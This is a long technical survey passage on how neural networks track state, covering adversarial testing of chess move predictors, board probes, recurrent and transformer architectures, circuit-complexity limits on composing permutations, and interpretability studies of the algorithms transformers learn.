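In Othello, models tended to treat two different boards alike if the same next moves were legal on both. A model could confuse the chess positions with knights on c3 and a3 in the same way. This is consistent with the accurate board probes, because activations can contain information that fine-tuning doesn't most readily use. A model originally trained to predict the next legal move may well represent the set of legal moves more prominently than the full board.

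### Moves chosen to cause a mistake

Balogh and Jelasity avoid the cutoff by looking only at the model's first choice of move. They call a model sound if that choice is legal after every legal game. A single illegal choice disproves soundness, but there are far too many games to check them all, so they wrote programs that play White against the model and try to make it choose an illegal move.

Their main program, the Illegal Move Oracle, looks one move ahead. For each legal move a, it computes

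f(a) = the highest probability that the model gives to any illegal reply after a,

and plays the move with the highest f(a). The program's own moves are always legal. Another version uses the total probability of illegal replies instead of the highest one.

They trained 24 transformers with 86 million weights each, using six datasets and four training objectives. Each model played 1,000 games against each program, starting from ten-move openings in its own training data. The table shows the models trained with ordinary next-token prediction. The last two columns give the share of games in which the model made a mistake against an opponent that moved at random and against the program that used total probability.

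| Training games | Legal moves on new games | Mistake against random moves | Mistake against the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34% | 95.4% | 100.0% |
| 10 million random | 99.86% | 67.3% | 99.4% |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.40% | 82.3% | 100.0% |
| 8 million by chess engines | 99.77% | 14.9% | 64.4% |
| 16 million human | 99.85% | 10.7% | 48.1% |

None of the 24 models was sound. The rate of legal moves is a poor measure of how easily a model can be led into a mistake. The models trained on 10 million random games and on 16 million human games had almost the same rate, but the program won about twice as often when the training games were random.

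A model can break the rules by making an illegal move or by wrongly predicting that the game is over. Against the Illegal Move Oracle, the model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 44.5% of games and wrongly ended the game in 50.2%. Wrongly ending the game seems less closely connected to where the pieces are.

The model trained on human games was much less reliable in unfamiliar positions. The Illegal Move Oracle caused a mistake in 38% to 39% of games that began with openings from the training data. The figure was 66.7% for games that began with 20 random legal moves, 78.5% with 40, and 86.4% with 60. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the model seemed sound mainly because it steered games towards familiar positions. They trained another 24 models with a different transformer design, LLaMA, and found the same patterns, with somewhat more mistakes.

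Some models were trained to predict the whole set of legal moves at each step, with equal probabilities, instead of the move a player had made. This objective teaches the rules more directly, but when the training data was human games, it raised the share of games with a mistake against random moves from 10.7% to 91.4%. These games were also much longer, averaging about 132 moves instead of 50, probably because a model that gives good and bad moves the same probability has no tendency to win. Many of these models broke down suddenly when games exceeded 150 moves, the longest length in the training data. With training on 10 million random games, where neither objective rewards good play, the new objective lengthened the average game against the Illegal Move Oracle from 51.5 to 81.4 moves. It therefore seems to help with the rules, but only up to the game lengths seen in training.

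### Does an accurate board prevent illegal moves?

Balogh and Jelasity also wrote a program that chooses the move that most increases the error of a linear board probe. If the model relied on the board state that the probe decodes, these moves should have caused it to make many illegal moves. The program did make the probe less accurate, but against the model trained on 10 million random games, it caused a mistake in only 54.1% of games, fewer than random moves did.

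Training the model and the probe together didn't help either. With 10 million random games, this raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% to almost 100%, but the Illegal Move Oracle still caused a mistake in about 97% of games. When the program that targeted the probe caused an illegal move, the move was usually illegal on the probe's board too. For the model trained on human games, only 19.3% of these moves would have been legal on that board. The probe often had the relevant squares right when the model chose an illegal move.

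Balogh and Jelasity also compared the gradients of the probe's error and the model's prediction error. Each gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase that error, and the two were almost perpendicular. They conclude that the board the probe extracts has little or no causal role in most of their models.

This conclusion is too strong if it is about the board representation in general. Their probes read only the last layer, and the only step after it turns activations into token scores. Karvonen's single-layer edits to the eight-layer model succeeded most often in the middle (85.5%) and much less often at the end (42.5%). Davis and colleagues also found late edits to a chess model less effective. The model may use the board in its middle layers to work out its move, leaving a copy in the last layer that no longer affects the move. Perpendicular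 gradients are also weak evidence, because two unrelated directions in a 768-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular.

Still, the results are a good reason not to infer legal play from an accurate probe. The Illegal Move Oracle produced relatively many rule errors, such as moving a piece in the wrong direction or moving one that has to stay where it is. A model could make these errors even if it represented every piece's position correctly.

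### Training a model to output the board

In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) train models to output the board after every move. This shows how well different architectures learn to update the board when training directly rewards it, but it can't show whether a board representation emerges by itself in a model trained only to predict moves.

The models learned from 10 million human games. They output 75 labels, 64 for the squares and 11 for things like whose turn it is, castling rights and move counters. An answer counts as correct only if all 75 are right. Three tests use 10,000 games each: new human games, random legal games cut to the same lengths as the human ones, and the random games at full length. The human test games average about 69 moves, and the full random games about 328.

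Walker and Lyons compared a transformer with three recurrent networks: SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. A recurrent network keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it with each new move. In simplified form, the update is

hₜ = A(xₜ)hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ),

where h is the memory, x is the latest move, and A and b determine how the move changes the memory. The table gives the share of positions with every label correct for models with about 8 million weights and for the largest models, which have 35 to 43 million.

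| Model | Human games | Random, human lengths | Random, full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 8M | 74.4% | 39.1% | 8.6% |
| SLiCE, 8M | 96.6% | 74.7% | 33.2% |
| Mamba-3, 8M | 98.1% | 81.6% | 33.3% |
| Gated DeltaNet, 8M | 99.1% | 88.4% | 36.2% |
| Transformer, largest | 99.96% | 97.4% | 72.9% |
| SLiCE, largest | 99.95% | 96.6% | 73.5% |
| Mamba-3, largest | 99.99% | 99.0% | 81.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet, largest | 99.96% | 98.7% | 61.2% |

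The recurrent networks have a large advantage at 8 million weights, where all the models have only two layers. With six layers, the transformer catches up on human games and does better than SLiCE on random games of human length. This fits the earlier argument that a transformer needs depth to make repeated updates, although the larger models are also wider.

Simple memorisation doesn't explain the near-perfect scores on human games. About 17% of the test sequences and 23% of the test positions also appear in the training data, but the largest models still got at least 99.93% right when Walker and Lyons left out either group. The largest transformer tracked every position correctly in 99.6% of human games but in only 76.6% of random games of the same lengths. Every move token in the random games occurs in training, but the combinations of moves and the positions they produce are new.

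Full-length games mix this problem with another one, counting moves. The largest Gated DeltaNet model got the whole board right 87.4% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the transformer. But it got both move counters right only 65.9% of the time, which contributed a lot to its low overall score. The transformer got every label right for 99.99% of positions in the first 20 moves and for none between moves 500 and 520. Even in those late positions, 93.5% of its individual labels were correct, so it got about five of the 75 wrong on average.

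Walker and Lyons also tested versions of the recurrent networks with simpler updates. In the simpler version of SLiCE, each number in the memory changes separately, while in the full version small groups of numbers can mix. The full version did better by 5 to 22 percentage points on random games of human length. Mamba-3 beat the simpler Mamba-2 by 3 to 13 points. In both comparisons the better version also had more weights, but size can't be the whole explanation, because a full SLiCE model with 18.6 million weights beat a simpler one with 27.2 million. Allowing Gated DeltaNet's updates to reverse the sign of stored quantities added no weights and raised accuracy at every size except the largest, where it lowered accuracy by 0.15 points.

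### Random games and human games

The Othello and taxi results suggest that random training data makes models more consistent, but the chess models trained on random games were the easiest to lead into a mistake. These findings are compatible because the tests measure different things. Balogh and Jelasity also compared the moves each model accepts, using a cutoff of 1%, with the legal moves, and the models trained on random games matched the legal moves more closely. Models trained on good games reject many legal moves because strong players avoid them, and ordinary next-token training gives the models no way to distinguish bad moves from illegal ones.

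The soundness test uses only the model's first choice, which favours models that put most of their probability on a few moves. On new games of the kind it was trained on, the model trained on 10 million random games was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 33 equally likely moves, compared with about five for the model trained on human games. When 33 legal moves share the probability equally, each gets about 3%, so an illegal move needs only slightly more than that to become the first choice, but it would need far more to overtake a strong player's favourite move.

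The amount of data also matters, and the Othello comparison doesn't separate it from the kind of data, because the model trained on random games had well over 100 times as many games. Balogh and Jelasity trained chess models on 500,000 games of each kind, and the random games gave no advantage in soundness. The program caused a mistake in every game against both models, and random moves caused a mistake more often against the model trained on random games. Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because each model started from openings in its own training data. Starting both from the same positions, some typical of human play and some random, would better show what the training games contribute.

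## Why is composing permutations a hard test of state tracking?

In the story about the boxes, a network can find the key by looking up the last sentence that names it. That doesn't work if the sentences read "Swap the contents of Box A and Box B", because they don't name the key, and where a swap moves it depends on where it was before. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, point out that this difference in wording can determine how hard a task is. A story in which five people keep trading coins is among the hardest tasks, while the format that Kim and Schuster illustrate is not.

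A permutation reorders a fixed set of objects, and composing several permutations means working out their combined result. This is the same kind of task as the trading story, but without words, so a network has no vocabulary to exploit. Almost any permutation in the sequence can also change where any object ends up.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, write a permutation of five objects as five digits, each of which says where the object in that place goes. In 42315, the object in place 1 goes to place 4, the object in place 4 goes to place 1, and the others stay. In 12534, the objects in places 3, 4 and 5 go to places 5, 3 and 4. Applying one after the other to the objects A to E gives:

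| | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | C | D | E |
| After 42315 | D | B | C | A | E |
| After 12534 | D | B | A | E | C |

A has ended up in place 3, B in place 2, C in place 5, D in place 1 and E in place 4, so the two permutations together equal the single permutation 32514. Mathematicians call a sequence of permutations a "word", and the word problem is the task of finding the single permutation equal to a word of any length. S3, the set of all permutations of three objects, has six members, and S5, the set for five objects, has 120.

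Every permutation can be built from swaps of two objects, and its parity is whether this takes an even or an odd number of swaps. For example, 42315 takes one swap, so it is odd, and 12534 takes two, so it is even. Parities add like odd and even numbers, so 32514, a composition of these two, is odd, and it takes three swaps. To find the parity of a long sequence, a network only has to count the odd permutations in it. With two objects, parity determines the permutation, so the task is the same as working out whether a light is on after many flips of its switch.

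### Why three objects are easier than five

With three objects, the order of events already matters. Let 213 swap the first two places and 132 the last two:

- 213, then 132: ABC → BAC → BCA
- 132, then 213: ABC → ACB → CAB

Both sequences contain the same two events, so a network that only counted how often each event occurred would give the same answer for both.

Counting still works if the network does it in two stages. Let r be the rotation 231, which moves every object one place to the right and the last one to the front, and let s be the swap 213. Each permutation in S3 is the same as making r some number of times, a, and then s some number of times, b, where a is 0, 1 or 2 and b is 0 or 1. For example, 132 is one rotation followed by one s. A swap also reverses the direction of the rotations that come after it, since making s and then r has the same effect as making r backwards and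 then s. For a whole sequence of events, the totals are therefore

b = b₁ + b₂ + b₃ + … (mod 2)

a = a₁ + σ₂a₂ + σ₃a₃ + … (mod 3),

where "mod" means that only the remainder after division counts, and σᵢ is −1 if an odd number of swaps came before event i and +1 otherwise. The first stage finds the parity up to each event. The second adds up the rotations with the signs from the first. In the example, 213 has a = 0 and b = 1, while 132 has a = 1 and b = 1. The first order gives a = 0 − 1, which is 2 (mod 3), and two rotations turn ABC into BCA. The second gives a = 1 − 0 = 1, and one rotation gives CAB. However long the sequence is, there are only two stages, and a network can add all the terms of a sum at once.

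Mathematicians call a set of permutations solvable if it breaks down into counts like this. S4 does too, with more stages. S5 does not. Parity is again the first stage, but it leaves the 60 even permutations, known as A5, and these don't break down any further. To see why, let x rotate the first three places and y the last three. Make x, make y, undo x and undo y:

ABCDE → CABDE → CAEBD → AECBD → AEBDC

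Undoing x and y reverses whatever they added to a count, so every possible count returns to its starting value, yet B, C and E have moved. Any rotation of three objects can arise in this way, and such rotations generate all 60 even permutations, so no count beyond parity can give any information about the result. With only three objects, making and undoing two swaps can leave a rotation, but the method then stops working because making and undoing two rotations returns every object to its place.

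### What a fixed number of layers can compute

These four steps can also compute a logical "and". Suppose a sequence contains x and the step that undoes it only if statement p is true, and y and the step that undoes it only if statement q is true. If either statement is false, the remaining steps cancel. Objects move only if both are true, so the sequence computes "p and q". The result is itself a rotation of three objects, so it can serve as x or y in a longer sequence. Nested logical formulas can be turned into sequences of permutations this way. In 1986, David Barrington used this kind of construction to prove that the word problem for S5 is as hard as any problem in a class called NC1.

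NC1 is a class of problems defined by the circuits that solve them. A circuit's depth is the longest chain of logic gates from input to output. In NC1, each gate reads at most two inputs, and the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the length adds only a fixed amount of depth. In the class TC0, the depth is fixed, but each gate can read any number of inputs and check whether at least k of them are on. In both classes, the number of gates may grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. TC0 contains the word problem for every solvable group, including S3, as *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) recounts.

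A transformer with a fixed number of layers is such a machine, because attention adds up contributions from many positions at once and the layers limit the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal showed earlier that these transformers are within TC0 if the number of bits in each activation grows no faster than the logarithm of the sequence length. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can solve the S5 problem for sequences of every length.

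Everything in TC0 is also in NC1. The two are widely believed to differ, but as of early December 2026 nobody had proved it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) assumes that they differ in its results about transformers. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that there are no strong lower bounds even for threshold circuits of depth three. AI may have made progress on a related question. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, an OpenAI preprint of 24 November includes an argument that general circuits need at least n(log n)ᵃ gates, for some positive a, to check whether a list of n items contains a duplicate, but independent specialists have yet to verify it. Earlier bounds of this sort grew only in proportion to n. Even if the new bound holds, it can't separate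 TC0 from NC1, because a circuit of constant depth can check for duplicates by comparing all pairs at once.

The conjecture also matters for tasks such as following a chess game. Merrill and colleagues show that this task contains the S5 problem if the notation gives only each move's starting square and destination. Their board has a black rook and four black queens side by side on the back rank. A fixed series of twelve moves swaps the pieces on a8 and c8. One piece goes through a7 and c7 and the other through c6 and a6, while White moves a piece back and forth. Similar series produce every other swap, so a model that could follow any such game could compose any permutations. These games are a worst case and look nothing like the ones people play. Notation that names the piece may also make tracking easier.

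### Depth that grows with the logarithm

The limit applies only to transformers of fixed depth. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can track any system with finitely many states if its depth grows slowly, with the logarithm of the sequence length. It does this by combining neighbouring stretches of events in parallel. Their construction needs different weights for each length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) removed this requirement in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* with a transformer that repeats the same block of eight layers more times for longer inputs.

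If the layers need not repeat, a sequence of n events takes

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Merrill and Sabharwal give lengths of about 107 for 32 layers and 440,000 for 80, but these figures leave out the rounding. With it, the formula guarantees 64 and about 262,000 events. Making the network wider instead is far less efficient. At a fixed depth, the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial, assuming again that TC0 and NC1 differ.

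The formula gives a depth that is sufficient for one construction, not the minimum any network needs, so it doesn't show that Othello-GPT's eight layers are too few for 60 moves. Nor does it show that 29 layers would be enough, because the constructions assume a small set of states. In the one by Liu and colleagues, the width of the MLPs grows with the square of the number of states, which is manageable for five objects but infeasible for the roughly 10²⁸ positions of Othello. A network of any depth therefore has to use the structure of the game to track the board.

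### Recurrent networks and negative eigenvalues

Even a one-layer recurrent network updates its memory once per event, and Merrill and colleagues note that this lets an ordinary recurrent network express the S5 problem. But its updates are hard to compute in parallel, which makes training slow. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba avoid this by using the simpler, linear kind of update found in the recurrent chess models. This update multiplies the memory h by a matrix A and adds a term for the new event.

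Merrill and colleagues proved that S4 and Mamba fall within TC0, just like transformers. Their title refers to an "illusion" because these models have a memory that they update at every step but can't track every kind of state. The effect of a long sequence on the memory depends on the product of all the matrices A. In S4, A is the same for every event. In Mamba, A depends on the event but is diagonal, so it multiplies each number in the memory by a separate factor. The order in which these factors are multiplied doesn't change the result, but the order in which permutations are composed can. Merrill and colleagues also proved that one layer can express the S5 problem if A is a full matrix that depends on the event.

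Mamba had trouble even with the light switch. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, traced this to the eigenvalues of A, the factors by which A scales vectors whose direction it keeps or exactly reverses. A memory of one number, h, can track the switch by changing h to −h + 1 at each flip, so that it alternates between 0 and 1. This requires a factor of −1, but the common designs allowed only factors between 0 and 1. With a factor in that range, repeated flips push h towards some value or make it grow without end, and after enough flips a computer with limited precision can no longer tell whether the number of flips was odd or even.

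The same restriction prevents swaps in DeltaNet, a network whose matrices have the form A = I − βkkᵀ, where I leaves the memory unchanged, k is a vector of length 1 and β lies between 0 and 1. Take a memory (h₁, h₂, h₃) and k = (1, −1, 0)/√2:

- β = 1 gives ((h₁ + h₂)/2, (h₁ + h₂)/2, h₃)
- β = 2 gives (h₂, h₁, h₃)

At β = 1, the network averages the first two numbers, which erases their order. At β = 2, it swaps them. Grazzi and colleagues therefore doubled the range of β, which allows eigenvalues down to −1 and requires no extra computation.

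In networks trained to compute parity on sequences of up to 40 symbols and tested on 40 to 256, allowing negative eigenvalues raised the best score from 0.000 to 1.000 for Mamba and from 0.017 to 1.000 for DeltaNet, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A transformer scored 0.022. Swaps are harder for Mamba, because a diagonal matrix can reverse a number's sign but can't exchange two numbers. Mamba did poorly on S5, the group of permutations of five objects, with or without negative eigenvalues. A one-layer DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues fully learned to track five objects when every event was a single swap. But a general permutation of five objects can take four swaps, and each DeltaNet layer makes only one per event.

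### Four levels of difficulty

Parity is far easier to track than S5, and much of what programs do is easier than either. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* sorts state tracking into four levels and illustrates them with ways of changing a variable. Each level in the table includes the ones above it.

| Level | Example | What the network has to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Constant variables ("r-trivial") | `let x = 4` | One assignment that never changes |
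| Overwritten variables ("aperiodic") | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | The latest assignment |
| Self-incremented variables ("soluble") | `x = x + 5` | A running total that wraps round at some maximum |
| Swapped variables ("general finite") | `(x, y) = (y, x)` | All the swaps, in order |

The division rests on a theorem by Krohn and Rhodes, which shows that any system with finitely many states can be broken into simple components, somewhat as a whole number can be factored into primes. The third level allows the counts used to solve S3, and the fourth also allows components like A5. Swapping variables therefore reaches the full difficulty of the fourth level only with at least five variables. Swapping three variables is the S3 problem, which belongs on the third level.

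Which levels a transformer can solve depends on its numerical precision. Attention can count events by averaging over all n positions, so that each event contributes 1/n. With a fixed number of bits, these contributions eventually become too small to register. In the paper's main model of arithmetic, a fixed-precision transformer can solve only the first level for every input length. Adding precision only within attention lets it solve part of the second. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the length, an idealised transformer that splits its attention equally among the best-matching positions can solve exactly the first three levels, provided that TC0 and NC1 differ. Nobody knows whether ordinary attention can do as much. Real models have a fixed number of bits but also a maximum input length, so it isn't obvious which assumption describes them better.

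For Gated DeltaNet, a close relative of DeltaNet, the eigenvalues matter more. With negative eigenvalues, it can solve all four levels at fixed precision. Without them, it can solve the whole second level and, surprisingly, some problems on the third. The paper constructs a version that distinguishes odd from even lengths with no negative eigenvalues. This is compatible with the apparently contrary result from Grazzi and colleagues because their proof assumes that the network multiplies without rounding, while the new construction uses rounding errors to make the memory alternate. These limits therefore depend on details of arithmetic that have little to do with states or permutations.

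### What training finds

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 different systems, using sequences of 100 events. For each system, including S5, the best model got more than 99% right on new sequences. The training data covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so memorisation can't explain this accuracy. We evidently can't infer much about sequences of 100 events from a limit that holds for arbitrarily long ones. But these results are the best of 20 runs, and training was unstable.

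The solutions were also unreliable on problems that are easy in theory. One layer is enough to compute parity, but the models' accuracy fell on longer sequences and on sequences with an unusual share of flips. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models count the flips and then look up whether the count is odd, which fails for counts that were rare or absent in training. An LSTM, which is a recurrent network, did not have this problem.

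Merrill and colleagues compared three sets of 60 operations that differ only in how the operations combine. The first is addition modulo 60, the second is A5, and the third is solvable even though order matters in it. A single layer of an ordinary recurrent network, or of their extended state-space model, learned all three at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers for longer sequences of A5, as predicted, but also for the third set, which lies within TC0. Merrill and colleagues left open whether these architectures can't express a constant-depth solution for the third set or just fail to learn one. For transformers, the constructions by Liu and colleagues and in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* suggest that learning is the obstacle, at least if the idealised attention they use is close enough to real attention.

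Recurrent networks show the same gap. Grazzi and colleagues proved that networks combining several DeltaNet-style matrices per event can track all of S5. But when they trained DeltaNet and Mamba models with up to five layers on unrestricted permutations, none got whole sequences right, even at the training length of 32. Spreading each permutation over four tokens lets DeltaNet apply up to four swaps per permutation, and with this change a five-layer model with negative eigenvalues tracked about 50 permutations.

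Merrill and Sabharwal provide the closest match between theory and training. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences from A5 and recorded, for each depth, the longest sequence on which the best model was still at least 95% accurate. Doubling this length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in their formula. The fitted line gives a length of about 23 permutations for 6 layers and about 310 for 24. Doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven permutations. A network that combines neighbouring stretches in parallel should scale this way, but accuracy alone can't show that the trained models work like that.

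## Which method do transformers learn for composing a long sequence of permutations?

To find out how transformers compose permutations, Li, Guo and Andreas worked out what activation patterns each of four possible methods would produce, then compared these with the activations of trained models.

They generated a million different sequences of 100 permutations in both S3 and S5 and used 90% of them for training. Their main model was Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model already pretrained on ordinary text. It read one permutation at a time and learned to predict the state after each one, so every sequence gave it 100 states to predict. Memorisation can't explain success on new sequences, because there are about 10⁷⁸ possible sequences of this length even with only three objects.

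### Four ways to do it

Take eight permutations of three objects, where each digit again says where the object in that place goes: 213, 132, 213, 231, 321, 213, 312, 132. The sequential method applies them one after another:

ABC → BAC → BCA → CBA → ACB → BCA → CBA → BAC → BCA

The state after the first permutation is that permutation, so this takes seven compositions, and each needs the result of the one before. In a transformer, each position would hold its own permutation until the previous position had computed its state, then compose the two in the next layer.

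The associative algorithm uses the fact that neighbouring permutations can be combined first without changing the result:

- Level 1: 213 and 132 make 312, 213 and 231 make 321, 321 and 213 make 312, 312 and 132 make 213
- Level 2: 312 and 321 make 132, 312 and 213 make 321
- Level 3: 132 and 321 make 312

The last result, 312, turns ABC into BCA, as before. There are still seven compositions, but four happen at once, then two at once, then the last one, so the longest chain has only three.

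The model also has to give the state at positions 1 to 7, so every position builds up its own stretch. If h(t, l) is what position t holds after layer l, the rule is

h(t, l) = h(t − 2ˡ⁻¹, l − 1) · h(t, l − 1),

where the dot means "and then". A position stops when its stretch reaches the start of the sequence. The table shows which permutations each position has combined.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
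|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 | 7–8 |
| After layer 2 | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 2–5 | 3–6 | 4–7 | 5–8 |
| After layer 3 | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 1–5 | 1–6 | 1–7 | 1–8 |

After layer 2, position 8 holds the combined effect of the last four permutations. This determines how they would rearrange any order but not what the current order is, so this entry, like many of the others, is not a state of the world.

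To compose 100 permutations, the sequential method would need 99 layers because it adds one permutation per layer. The associative algorithm would need seven, because each layer doubles the number of permutations covered, and six doublings cover only 64 while seven cover 128. A 12-layer model that is right at position 100 therefore can't be using the sequential method.

The parallel method, which works only for S3, is the two-stage count described earlier. It first finds the parity up to each event, then adds up the rotations with the right signs. It takes the same number of layers for a sequence of any length, and every position finishes at the same layer.

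In the parity-associative algorithm, each position separately holds the parity of the state so far and a "complement", which is whatever else is needed to identify the state. Knowing the parity narrows the state to three possibilities in S3 and 60 in S5. The model finds the parity in its first few layers by counting odd permutations, and it builds up the complement by doubling, as in the associative algorithm. Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for solving the problem this way.

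### What each method would leave behind

Li and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer to predict the current state, and others to predict only its parity. They also used a form of activation patching called prefix patching. Take two sequences that differ only in their first permutation and lead to different final states, s and s′. The researchers ran the model on the sequence that leads to s′, but at one layer they overwrote the activations at all positions up to some point with those from the other run. The score is

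R = (D* − D₂) / (D₁ − D₂), with D = log p(s) − log p(s′),

where D₁ comes from the normal run that leads to s, D₂ from the normal run that leads to s′, and D* from the patched run. R is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it fully restores s.

The length of the prefix that restores s shows how far the effect of the first permutation has travelled towards the final answer. In the example with eight permutations, the associative algorithm passes this effect from position 1 to position 2, then to 4, then to 8. Patching position 1 is enough before the first layer, but the patch has to include position 2 after layer 1 and position 4 after layer 2.

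| Method | Prefix that restores the answer | State probe | Parity probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One position longer per layer | Rises in a straight line | Rises with the state, or stays at chance |
| Parallel (S3 only) | The first position, then suddenly the whole sequence | Perfect from a fixed layer | Perfect from a fixed layer |
| Associative | Doubles with each layer | Share of correct positions doubles with each layer | Rises with the state, or stays at chance |
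| Parity-associative | Depends on whether s and s′ have the same parity | Share of correct positions doubles with each layer | Perfect after a few layers |

For the parity-associative algorithm, patching gives the same doubling pattern as the associative algorithm if s and s′ have the same parity. If they don't, the last position has the wrong parity once the early layers have computed it. A shorter patch can still restore the right complement, but only a patch that includes the last position can correct the parity. Averaged over all pairs, patching therefore restores the answer about halfway in a region of the middle layers.

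### Two patterns, on three objects and on five

Some trained models matched the associative algorithm, and the rest matched the parity-associative algorithm. Both types appeared on S3 and on S5, and sometimes two training runs that differed only in the order of the data produced different types. Probing and patching always gave the same classification for a given model. No model showed the sequential or the parallel pattern.

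Patching indicates that the parity-associative models compute the parity around layers 3 to 5. On S3, the probes detect it slightly earlier. From about layer 2, they give the correct state a probability of one third on sequences too long for the model to have finished, as expected when the parity is known and three states remain possible.

In the associative models, a linear probe could read the state, but it could read the parity only at the last layer or not at all. This can happen even though the state determines the parity. Suppose a model represented the six states of S3 as the corners of a hexagon, alternating between even and odd. A linear probe could pick out any one corner, but no straight line would separate the three even corners from the three odd ones. The linear probes for black and white discs in Othello failed for a similar reason.

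The parity-associative models have a tidier geometry. Near the last layer, the six states of S3 form a triangular prism, with the three even states on one triangular face and the three odd states on the other. Each edge between the two faces joins an even and an odd state with the same complement. These pairings varied between runs. One possible pairing is 123 with 213, 312 with 132, and 231 with 321, where each pair differs by a swap of the first two digits. Li and colleagues suggest that the runs may have found different ways of building S3 from a swap and a rotation. The 120 states of S5 don't fit into three dimensions as neatly. In the S5 model that Li and colleagues plotted, even and odd states were again separate, and along the other two directions the states formed four clusters based on the position of the digit 1.

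The parity-associative models also had "parity heads" in their early layers, which attend mostly to odd permutations. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it attended significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones. The two highest scores were 90% and 86% in a parity-associative model of S3, and 84% and 81% in one of S5. No head in the associative models they tested scored above 6%. Some parity heads cover only part of the sequence, such as the middle or the end. Parity heads are what we would expect in a model that counts odd permutations, but a head's attention alone doesn't prove that it does the counting.

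In the associative models, the strongest attention links form a rough tree with extra and crossing branches, and the links in later layers go back to more distant positions. Li and colleagues suspect that several trees overlap, which makes sense because each position has to compute its own answer.

The main patching test tracks only the first permutation, so the researchers also set activations to zero at one position at a time. In the early layers, zeroing any position badly hurt performance. In deeper layers, the positions that mattered were increasingly far apart, and in the last layers none mattered. This is evidence that the doubling pattern holds for the rest of the sequence too.

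### How the methods differ in practice

Li and colleagues recorded the sequence length at which each model's accuracy first dropped below 98%. Models of both types were almost perfect up to a cutoff near the training length of 100, then quickly got much worse. Accuracy on the state and on its parity fell below 98% at the same length in the associative models, while in the parity-associative models the parity stayed accurate at much greater lengths than the state. The associative models generally did better on long sequences.

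The difference appears early in training. Both types of model improve by handling longer and longer sequences, rather than by getting gradually better at every length. The associative models learn the parity and the state together. The parity-associative models first learn the parity for all 100 positions, then go back and learn the rest of the state. They also tend to learn more slowly and end with a higher prediction error.

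In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 permutations, then on 25, 50 and finally 100. All five learned to handle 25, but only two still did well when the length rose to 50. Those two became associative models, and the other three became parity-associative. The researchers had hoped to favour the associative algorithm by starting with short sequences, where they thought parity would be less useful, but this had no obvious effect.

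### Choosing the method in advance

Model size hardly affected which method a model learned, while the network's design and starting weights mattered more. GPT-2 models were split about evenly between the two methods, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights. The two designs differ in several ways, including how they encode positions, and the study doesn't establish which difference is responsible. For these comparisons, the researchers classified models by their accuracy at different lengths after 10,000 training steps, without waiting for the full patching and probing patterns to appear.

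A preliminary task could steer which algorithm a model learned. Models first trained to predict only the parity went on to learn the parity-associative algorithm, even when they were pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended towards the associative one. Adding a reward for making the parity linearly readable in an early layer had the same effect.

A task with no obvious connection to composing permutations had the opposite effect. The researchers generated documents whose words were the six permutations of S3. Each document mixed four topics, and certain words were more common in each topic. Models first trained from random weights to predict the next word in these documents always went on to learn the associative algorithm. A second set of topics gave the same result, but documents of completely random words had no effect. The documents therefore need some structure, but it isn't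 clear why learning word frequencies would make models less likely to count.

The parity result is easier to explain. In *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), an MIT news article about the study, Li says that models that use a heuristic early in training start to build it into their mechanisms. Parity is an unusual heuristic because it is never wrong, but it doesn't identify the state by itself, so a model that has learned it still has to find the complement.

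### The step nobody has explained

Li and colleagues do not specify the function that a parity-associative model uses to combine two complements. They report that the models seem to combine them in a brittle way, perhaps using heuristics or memorisation.

The complements alone can't be enough. Suppose a model records only which of the pairs above each stretch belongs to. If the first stretch is 231 and the second is 123, which moves nothing, the result is 231. If the second stretch is instead 213, which is in the same pair as 123, the result is 132, which is in a different pair from 231. The model would have to give two different answers for the same two complements.

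A proof by Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, implies that no other pairing would help. If the summaries of two stretches always determine the same kind of summary for the whole, then the permutations with the same summary as "move nothing" must form a normal subgroup. For a complement shared by one even and one odd permutation, this subgroup would have two members, but neither S3 nor S5 has a normal subgroup of that size.

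An exact method therefore has to use parity again whenever it combines complements, and it needs the parity of a stretch, not of everything up to that point. The model could get this by comparing the parities at the two ends of the stretch. This adds a step to each doubling, which may be one reason these models do worse on long sequences, but no experiment has tested that explanation.

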